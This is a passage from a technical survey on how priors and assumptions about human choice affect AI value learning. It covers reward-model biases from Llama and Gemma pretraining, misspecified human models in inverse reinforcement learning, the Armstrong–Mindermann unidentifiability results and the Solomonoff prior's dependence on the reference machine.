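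The method of computation can also change how much a prior affects the result. An earlier variational method, by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, has a setting that controls how closely the inferred rewards must agree with the inferred values of actions. Bajgar and colleagues varied this setting on a nine-square grid while keeping the prior and the demonstrations fixed. At 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior. At 0.2, the rewards of five squares had standard deviations below 0.2, although the correct figures were between 40 and 64. At 0.5, there was almost no uncertainty left about eight of the nine rewards, with standard deviations below 0.001. A designer who saw only one of these results could easily mistake an error in the approximation for an effect of the prior or the data.

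### Inferring what a gambler believes

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade tested a different kind of wrong prior in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (October 2026). In their study, an observer watches a gambler learn which of four slot machines pays best. The observer sees which machine the gambler plays each time, but not the payouts, and tries to infer how much better the gambler currently believes one machine is than another. The gambler's beliefs may be wrong, so inferring them is different from inferring the machines' true payouts.

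The gambler starts with a normal prior for each machine's average payout and updates it after every play. More promising machines get a higher probability of being played, and so do machines about which the gambler is uncertain. The observer therefore has to correct for uncertainty, using the formula

believed gap = z₁ × s₁ − z₂ × s₂.

Machine 1 is the one the gambler plays most often over the whole run, and machine 2 is the alternative. The observer calculates each z from the probability that the gambler plays the corresponding machine. Each s is the standard deviation of the gambler's belief about that machine, which the observer can work out from the number of plays and the gambler's prior.

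Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer the wrong prior variance for one machine, multiplying the correct value by 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. They ran each case 100 times for 2,000 rounds. They also gave the observer the exact probabilities of the gambler's choices, so any error had to come from the wrong prior. With the right prior, the observer recovered the gambler's beliefs exactly, apart from rounding. Errors from a wrong prior were largest early on and generally shrank as the gambler kept playing. The effect was greatest when the wrong variance was for the best machine, which enters nearly every comparison.

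The reason is the same as for the estimates of how much a person values free time. After N plays, the standard deviation is

s = 1 / √(1/v + N),

where v is the prior variance and payouts have a variance of 1, as in the experiment. The correct v is also 1, so the gambler's prior counts for as much as one play. An observer who assumes a variance of 0.25 starts with a standard deviation half the correct size, but is only 11 percent too low after 10 plays and 1.5 percent too low after 100. An observer who assumes a variance of 4 starts at double the correct size and is 4 percent too high after 10 plays. By the same formula, the error lasts longer for a machine that the gambler soon abandons.

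This result is encouraging but limited in scope. The observer was wrong about something that gradually became irrelevant as the gambler gained experience. No such process would correct a wrong prior about why a person picks an apple. Petriconi and colleagues also measured errors only in rounds when the gambler was still exploring. Once the gambler plays one machine almost all the time, many different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour.

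### Reward models built from different language models

The largest experiments on starting points come from chatbot training. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to give the better answer a higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is usually built from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining, so it has a starting point that nobody chose for its values.

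*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models. Six started from versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and four from Google's Gemma. The researchers wrote 54 prompts, half variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. They recorded how each model ranked hundreds of possible one-word answers.

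The researchers interpreted the rankings using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. In response to the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing.

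The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The groups overlap considerably at this size. If both followed bell curves, a random score from the higher group would be higher than a random score from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

The differences are clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because a chatbot learns to produce them. For the Gemma-based models, the ten best answers included on average five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33, respectively, for the Llama-based models. Both groups ranked communion highly, so the Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based models.

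Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral themes. The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. This evidence is weaker because only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not change direction, so they may partly reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

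The same split between agency and communion appeared in the language models before they were turned into reward models, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers compared three sizes of Gemma with seven Llama models, using a score that combines how much two models differ on a word with how likely they are to produce it. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the Llama side in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

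### How much further training removes

Differences between published reward models could also come from their developers' data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They used the same comparisons and training settings for both, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps.

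In the main run, each model trained on about 77,000 comparisons. The gap was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but part of the gap remained.

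The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. Changing the source made little difference. A gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based models remained in most runs, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two close together.

A reward model built from a 3-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen family did not follow this pattern. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during the main run and may have widened, and it was still there after 106,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues describe this part as exploratory, and a larger dataset might still close the gap.

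They also examined two reward models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and still found a large gap. That team used a different training method, which adds a penalty to preserve the original model's ability to generate text. The penalty may also preserve the original model's leanings, but nobody has trained the same models without it to check. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few to close the gap under ordinary training.

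In concurrent work published in 2026, Sonia Murthy and colleagues studied how language models trade off one value against another during training on human feedback. According to Christian and colleagues, Murthy's team found a similar pattern, in which the gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without closing.

These results cover only one-word answers from small models released in 2024. Brian Christian and other researchers had earlier found similar patterns in longer answers, but a preference for the word "freedom" need not lead to different advice about, say, leaving a job to care for a parent. Nobody has yet converted the gap into regret, which would measure how much worse off a user would be with one starting point than with the other.

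### Is a pretrained model a prior?

For one part of chatbot training, the comparison with a prior is nearly exact. When developers train a language model to earn high scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Christian and colleagues give the solution to this problem. If π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x, and r is the reward model's score, the ideal trained model has probabilities

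π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. If the original model is four times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", the score for "Freedom" must be higher by (ln 4)/β, or about 1.4/β, to make the two equally likely. Collecting more comparisons makes r more accurate but does not reduce the weight of π₀. The original model can therefore influence the chatbot twice, once through π₀ and again through the reward model's scores.

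However, the formula describes a prior over answers, and a value-learning agent needs a prior over reward functions. A reward model's starting point is a less exact match for a prior of that kind, because ordinary training includes no term that keeps the model close to where it started.

The starting point can still act like a prior, as a simple case shows. Suppose a model scores the earlier meal as h + t, where h is healthiness and t is taste, and training starts from h = 1 and t = 0. The data again determine only the total, which is 4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the error. Here the effects are equal, so both numbers rise by 1.5, giving h = 2.5 and t = 1.5. A Bayesian agent with normal priors centred on 1 and 0, and equal spreads, would reach the same estimates.

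A network's starting values can act as the prior's means, and its design can act as the prior's spreads. Suppose the network stores healthiness as a number u and calculates the score as 3u + t, with u and t both starting at zero. Each training step then changes the healthiness term, 3u, nine times as much as it changes t, and the two terms end at 3.6 and 0.4. The Bayesian agent reached the same split when its prior for health had three times the spread. Large networks are more complicated, but they can also fit the data in many ways, and their starting values affect which one they reach.

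The main argument against the analogy is that a starting point is a single setting of the network, with no probabilities attached. A Bayesian agent's prior includes how confident it is, which determines how much evidence it needs to change its mind. We can't tell from the Llama model's initial scores whether 10,000 comparisons or a million will be enough to change them. The number needed also depends on the training settings, which aren't part of Bayes' rule. For example, Christian and colleagues trained on every comparison twice, whereas a Bayesian agent would count each one once.

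The result of pretraining can be treated as a prior even though it was learned from data, because a Bayesian agent's posterior after one set of data is its prior for the next. But pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and how often people write about freedom is poor evidence of how much they value it.

Even a true Bayesian agent might have kept a gap after 77,000 comparisons. People who compare two chatbot answers usually judge things like accuracy, helpfulness and tone, and few of their choices probably bear on whether love or freedom is the greatest thing in the world. If a Bayesian agent needed 100,000 comparisons to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 on such a question, the log-odds formula implies that each comparison would provide about 0.00007 units of information. That is a third of what one flip provides about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time. A persistent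 gap could therefore mean that the starting point is hard to change with evidence, or that the data contained little evidence on this question. Training on comparisons that directly concern agency and communion would help distinguish these explanations.

The experiments also changed more than the starting point, because the Llama and Gemma models differ in size, design and vocabulary as well as in what they learned from pretraining. They may therefore differ in which reward functions they can easily represent. A cleaner test would start from two copies of one model that differ only in their earlier training. Christian and colleagues made such a pair by training a copy of Gemma on 360 examples to answer with words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", but they used the copy only to check that their measurements could detect the change. Training reward models from both copies on the same comparisons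 would show how quickly human feedback removes a difference of known size.

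## How much rests on assumptions about how people choose?

In most of the examples so far, the agent has known exactly how a person's values lead to their choices. In practice, any model of how people choose is somewhat wrong, and using only one amounts to adopting a prior that rules out all the others. A slightly wrong model often leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about the person's rewards, but mainly when the designer has already ruled out most reward functions. If the agent also has to infer how the person chooses, behaviour alone puts no limits on what their rewards could be.

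### A person who sometimes isn't paying attention

Suppose an apple is worth 1.39 more to a person than crisps. With α = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person would pick the apple 80 percent of the time. But this person picks at random on one day in ten, so they actually pick it 77 percent of the time. An agent that doesn't know about the lapses infers a difference of ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.21. This is 0.18 too low, and more data will not correct it.

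Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a limit on errors of this kind. They consider an agent that picks the reward parameters with the highest likelihood, which are also the peak of the posterior under a uniform prior. If θ stands for the true parameters and θ′ for the inferred ones, then on average

‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D(true choices ‖ assumed choices).

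D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts from the true rewards, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which implies that the log-likelihood per observation falls by at least c × d²/2 when the parameters move a distance d from the best-fitting values.

With plenty of data, the true parameters fit worse than a perfect model would by D per observation. The inferred parameters can't fit better than a perfect model, so they fit better than the true parameters by at most D. By log-concavity, this difference in fit is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, so the squared distance is at most 2D/c.

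In the apple example, D is about 0.0027. If the designer knows that the person never picks either food more than 90 percent of the time, c is 0.09 and the bound on the error is 0.25. If the choices could be as lopsided as 99 to 1, c drops to 0.0099 and the bound rises to 0.74, because a change in rewards has little effect on behaviour that is already nearly certain.

Potential shaping changes the rewards in a full reward function without changing behaviour, so c is zero and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the correct human model would have recovered the true rewards exactly from the same data. Their guarantee therefore applies only when the designer has narrowed the reward function to a few parameters that can be identified from behaviour.

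Log-concavity can also fail in simple situations. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up from the centre is best if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Without log-concavity, an almost perfect model of how a person chooses can lead to very wrong conclusions about their reward function. Hong and colleagues proved this for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state and under every reward function. The observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, yet the inferred parameters are far from the true ones. According to the theorem, the squared error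 exceeds half the largest possible value, but the construction guarantees only about a quarter of that value if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.

The trick resembles the narrow gap that Owhadi and colleagues used. The person behaves as the model predicts unless they have one particular set of rewards. With those rewards, they are strongly drawn to tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, for much the same reason that nobody would choose Owhadi and colleagues' model *b* in advance.

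### Tests with grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also bounded D for two common biases. When a person plans with a different discount factor from the one the agent assumes, D is at most 2kM/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the two factors, γ₁ and γ₂, where k is the number of actions and M is the largest reward. The bound is loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors near 0.98, as in their grids, a difference of 0.001 allows D to reach about 75, which would mean that a single choice shifts the odds by a factor of e⁷⁵ on average.

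Their experiments are more informative. On three small grids, a simulated person either tried to reach a goal without falling into lava or settled for a nearer square worth 1. The agent had to infer the goal's reward from this behaviour. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others cared too little about later rewards, but the agent assumed they did neither. The error in the inferred reward grew as actual behaviour diverged from what the agent assumed, but less than proportionally.

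Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent had to infer the landing pad's location from the flights of simulated pilots. Some of these pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. The researchers then recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate them. The human players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred location fell as the agent's model of the player became more like the imitation policy and less like a near-perfect pilot.

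In all these tests, the agent had to infer only one number and already knew the rest of the reward function. That is a very strong prior, and it probably explains much of the stability.

A biased person's choices can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of what the two nearby rewards are worth, but an overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An agent that knows about the optimism learns which reward the person prefers, while one that assumes rationality may conclude that the person doesn't mind the hole.

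### Options the person never noticed

The agent also needs to know what the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a larger, cheaper packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

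Suppose that someone who had compared both packets would buy the flashy one with probability 0.9 if they liked flashy packaging and 0.1 if they wanted good value. This shopper saw only one packet, so the purchase is equally likely either way and provides no evidence. But the robot assumes the shopper compared both, so it multiplies its odds that they like flashy packaging by 9 after each purchase. If it starts with a probability of 0.001, four purchases raise this to 0.87, so a sensible prior gives little protection against an error that recurs with every observation.

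Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four grids of 400 squares. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they had considered, and a robot with a uniform prior interpreted the demonstration as a choice from a different set of routes. The table shows how much more regret the robot had, on average, than one that knew the true set, so a negative number means the mistake helped. Each row covers 24 runs.

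| Did the person consider the best route? | The robot's assumed set of routes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some that the person considered | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some that the person did not consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot assumes they did | Adds some | 0.23 |
| No, but the robot assumes they did | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change the robot's route enough to matter. The average in the last row is high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. If the robot leaves out the poorer routes the person considered and adds better ones, the person's choice can look like the worst available. In one example, the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

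The regrets in the first two rows differ only in sign because swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that regret is zero on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and each mistake is as likely as its reverse. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and a robot that didn't account for this had a regret of 0.67.

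Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. Their peanut example shows that this also has a drawback, since the robot there mistakenly included a packet the shopper never noticed among the shopper's options.

### Which errors are tolerable?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, set a stricter standard by asking which wrong models of human choice still guarantee nearly correct inferred rewards, whatever the true rewards are. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 for the same ranking, about 0.5 for unrelated rankings and 1 for opposite rankings. They criticise the distance that Hong and colleagues use because it can be large when every reward is doubled, which leaves the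 ranking unchanged, and very small between two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs, which rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate found an exact condition for the Boltzmann model. An error is tolerable only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose rewards are close to the first person's. The lapses at lunch meet this condition, because the person acts as if the apple were worth 1.21 more than crisps instead of 1.39, and the apple still ranks first. A wrong value of α is also harmless by this standard, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

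By contrast, any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the agent's conclusion badly wrong. Suppose a person can go straight home from work or stop at a shop on the way. Take any reward function, add 900 to the reward for going to the shop, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel exactly, so the person behaves the same with or without them. With a discount factor of 0.91, they add up to −10, which could easily outweigh everything else the person cares about. An agent that wrongly assumes 0.91 therefore can't be sure of finding a reward function close to the true one.

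The same is true of any error about how actions lead to new states. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person who steps to the right on a slippery grid moves right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function rewards moves straight to the right, while another penalises them but rewards diagonal moves enough to compensate. A step to the right has the same average reward under both, so the person behaves the same way. If the agent believes that the grid isn't slippery, it will take the first reward function to favour stepping right and the second to discourage it.

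They also proved that a value-learning agent cannot always tolerate arbitrary small changes in a person's behaviour. If someone is almost indifferent between two options, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse which one they seem to prefer. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size does not solve this, because potential shaping can account for nearly all of that size.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to prove them. A prior can make such pairs unlikely. Few people would receive 900 for entering a shop and lose 1,000 on leaving it. If a prior limits every reward to between −10 and 10, the same error in the discount factor can change the value of stopping at the shop by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions but warn that the true reward function must be among those allowed.

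The errors also do little harm while the environment stays the same. An agent might explain a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour using the wrong discount factor. If it also plans with that factor, it still correctly concludes that the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one.

### Any rewards can explain any behaviour

An agent could try to infer the human model along with the rewards instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem under ideal conditions, in which the agent already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state. More observation can't help such an agent, because it already predicts the person perfectly.

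The agent looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the rewards are. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity about the reward function may remain even when the agent watches the person in other environments.

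The park example shows how different the explanations can be. All five pairs in the table fit the person's behaviour before the path flooded and the friend with a car started offering lifts.

| Planner | Reward function | What an agent maximising these rewards does after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Likes being in the park | Waits for the car and stays in the park |
| Follows this policy whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
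| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the person's usual action, 0 for others | Keeps setting out on the flooded path |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the person's usual action, 0 for others | Waits for the car, then leaves the park |
| Plans as badly as possible | Dislikes being in the park | Keeps setting out, which now avoids the park |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The last pair reverses both parts of the first, so the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

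If every reward function remains possible, the agent can't avoid the risk of a large regret. For any policy it might follow, its regret under a reward function R plus its regret under −R equals the difference between the best and worst values achievable under R, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. The bound covers only the worst case, and the probability of a large regret depends on the prior over planner-reward pairs.

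### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

One natural prior favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. It might seem that strange pairs would need longer programs, but they show that this is not so:

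1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Adding an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function gives a program for the person's policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, one can check whether an action is the one the policy would take, and give it a reward of 1 if so and 0 otherwise.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, whatever that pair is.

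Reversing the signs of both a planner and its reward function also takes only a few bits to describe, so a simplicity prior can't strongly favour the pair people would consider correct over the reversed pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any language that can express the necessary operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that reasonable languages can. In most programming languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. But one could invent a language where the symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program, and no accepted definition of "reasonable" excludes such a language.

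They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A correct planner would have to describe human biases precisely, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the planner would have to settle many questions that behaviour leaves open. Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes and have not found one.

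This part of the argument is weaker. A complex pair can still be the simplest way to generate a policy. The shortest program that reproduces a chess engine's moves probably contains a search procedure and a goal of winning, because a list of moves for every position would be far longer. If human behaviour is similar, the correct pair might be about as simple as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that the correct pair contains extra information about how far each decision falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step. But the extra information adds many bits only if no short program can extract it from the policy. Philosophers and economists have not found such a program, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because they never had a complete record of what a person would do in every situation.

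One could also object that the argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, as scientists do, because a theory with no laws could list everything that ever happens as an initial condition. But a physicist who only wants predictions doesn't need to separate laws from initial conditions, whereas an agent meant to help someone has to separate what that person wants from how they choose.

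### What an agent with a simplicity prior would do

A difference of a few bits can still matter to an agent that maximises expected reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the pair with the copying reward function (1 for the person's usual action and 0 for others) is 100 bits shorter than the correct pair, and that reversing either pair adds 5 bits. The reversed pairs are 32 times less probable than the originals, so they cancel only a small part of the originals' effect on the average reward. The pair with zero rewards doesn't affect which policy is best, however probable it is. The average reward therefore comes almost entirely from the copying reward function.

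Such an agent would repeat the person's usual actions. This is much better than doing the opposite of what they want, but the agent would keep sending them down the flooded path. In the states the person visits, the copying reward function is also the average reward that Lazzati and Metelli derived for people who never make mistakes. A prior that treats policies equally and one that favours short programs can therefore both lead the agent to imitate the person. If the correct pair were 10 bits shorter than the copying pair, it would have about 1,000 times the weight, and the agent would wait for the car. In a language where the reversed pairs were shorter, the agent would act against the person's wishes.

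Banning the three degenerate pairs by name would not help much, because slight variations could replace them. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of simplicity that include a program's running time. Under these measures, the pair with zero rewards is still about as simple as the policy, and so are the other two if planners can read the code that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes those three pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

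### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs what they call normative assumptions, which are about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't learn these from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, so people must already share some normative assumptions. The Boltzmann formula is a strong normative assumption, and Evans and colleagues' prior over temptation and false beliefs is a more flexible one.

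In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make a weaker assumption about a person who is still learning what to choose, such as someone trying different kinds of film. They assume only that the person's average loss per choice eventually approaches zero. In a single repeated choice, an agent can then do almost as well as the person, with a total loss at most 1 above the limit on the person's own loss. It does this by assuming that the person's latest action has all the reward and the others have none, which is the copying reward function again.

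Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward function from such a person's choices. For example, someone who always picks the best film reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. Under the stronger assumption that the person's choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known α, the agent can recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each action, provided it knows the sum of the rewards.

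*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method that assumes people maximise their utility but incur a cost for paying attention. The method uses linear inequalities to check whether a person's choices in several environments fit this assumption. If they do, it gives a range of possible utilities and attention costs instead of one answer. The assumption rules out planners that ignore rewards or deliberately minimise them, but the method can't separate preferences from mistakes unrelated to attention.

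*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores another option, learning people's biases from many tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a promising first attempt and describe two assumptions behind it. One is that the person is close to Boltzmann-rational, so the agent can start from that model and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour. The other is that the agent can learn the planner from examples for which somebody has supplied the rewards. According to Hong and colleagues, the 2019 paper concludes that learning biases without such prior knowledge is difficult.

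### Looking inside the decision

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems all concern behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob seems very confident, and she decides to call his bet. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. These two reward functions are exact opposites here, but either could explain the call. If she wanted the money, she would call because her cards made her expect to win, whereas if she wanted to flatter Bob, she would call because his confidence made her expect to lose.

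If Alice were a computer program, one could read its code to see which calculation it makes, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest, but a brain has no such labels. Commenting on a forum post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would consider even a perfect model of the brain insufficient without a function that reads beliefs, preferences and biases from it. One could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because an observer already makes many normative assumptions when interpreting other people's behavior.

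## How far does a Solomonoff predictor depend on its reference machine?

A simplicity prior depends on the choice of programming language, because the same hypothesis may take a short program in one language and a long one in another. If an agent only predicts what a person will do, a long enough record makes up for almost any choice of language, but if it must also work out what the person values, the choice can affect its conclusions however long the record is. Both results are easiest to see with the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

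### A prior made of coin flips

Suppose an agent records a person's answers to yes-or-no questions as a string of bits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To predict the next answer, it uses a reference machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. Now replace the program with a series of coin flips. The Solomonoff prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output starts with x. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, writes it as

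M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p that make U write a string starting with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and a program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it would produce the required output. Coin flips produce a particular 20-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The probability that the next answer is yes is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the record so far followed by a 1. Suppose that only two programs matter among those that fit the record. One has 10 bits and continues with a yes, and the other has 13 bits and continues with a no. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, so the odds of a yes are 8 to 1. (Some programs stop writing, so the probabilities of yes and no can sum to slightly less than 1 unless one rescales them.)

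The hypotheses can also involve chance, for example that the person says yes 70 percent of the time. Hutter explains that M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of all computable probability distributions and some closely related ones. Each has weight 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity.

### Translating between machines

Let V be a second universal machine. Because U can run any program, it can also run an interpreter for V's language. This interpreter is a fixed string of bits, t, that works as a translator. For every program p, machine U given t followed by p writes exactly what V writes given p alone. If t has c bits, two results follow:

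1. Take the shortest program for a string on V. Putting t in front of it gives a program for the same string on U, so the string's complexity on U is at most c bits higher than on V.
2. Every program p that adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the probability of x on V has a counterpart on U that is c bits longer and adds 2^(−c) times as much. The probability of x on U is therefore at least 2^(−c) times its probability on V.

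The same argument works in the other direction, with a translator from U's language to V's. If both translators are at most c bits long, changing the machine changes every complexity by at most c and every prior probability by a factor of at most 2^c. The bound on complexities is called the invariance theorem.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. The difference in complexity per bit between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the string grows, but for any fixed string, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. The factor of 2^c can also be enormous even when c is modest. Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for such a constant, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰.

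### How many errors can a machine cause?

For any string x of n bits, Hutter gives the bound

Σ |1 − M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)| ≤ Km(x) × ln 2, summed over t from 1 to n.

Each term on the left is one minus the probability that the agent assigned to the answer the person gave. Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x. If the person's answers follow a fixed rule that a program can compute, Km(x) never exceeds the length of that program, so the total error stays bounded however long the record becomes.

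*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states a simpler version, that the number of wrong predictions is at most the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. To see why, suppose the agent always predicts the more probable answer. Whenever it is wrong, the correct answer had a probability of at most 1/2, so M(x) falls by at least half. But if a K-bit program generates all the answers, M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times.

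If the person's answers are partly random, Hutter's bound is

Σ E[sₜ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2, summed over all t,

where μ is the true distribution, E is the average over the answers it might produce, and sₜ is the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If the probability of a yes is off by 0.1, so is the probability of a no, and the two errors together add 0.02 to the sum.

The table applies these bounds to one person and two machines. The shortest program for the person's behaviour is 200 bits long on machine A, and the translator that lets machine B run A's programs is 300 bits long.

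| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 200 bits | At most 500 bits |
| Wrong predictions, if the answers follow a fixed rule | At most 200 | At most 500 |
| The same as a share of 10,000 answers | At most 2% | At most 5% |
| Times a predicted probability is off by more than 0.1, if the answers are partly random | At most 6,931 on average | At most 17,329 on average |

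The 300 extra errors in the second row would hardly matter over a million answers. The 10,400 in the last row are more of a concern, because an agent that sees ten answers a day could take nearly three years to make them. These are upper limits, however, and the true numbers may be much lower.

### Short records

When a record is shorter than the translator, the bounds allow the agent to be wrong every time. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. A string s of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine, so its probability there is about 2^(−1,000,000). Another machine could write s if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise run the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is still universal, but it gives s a probability of at least 1/2.

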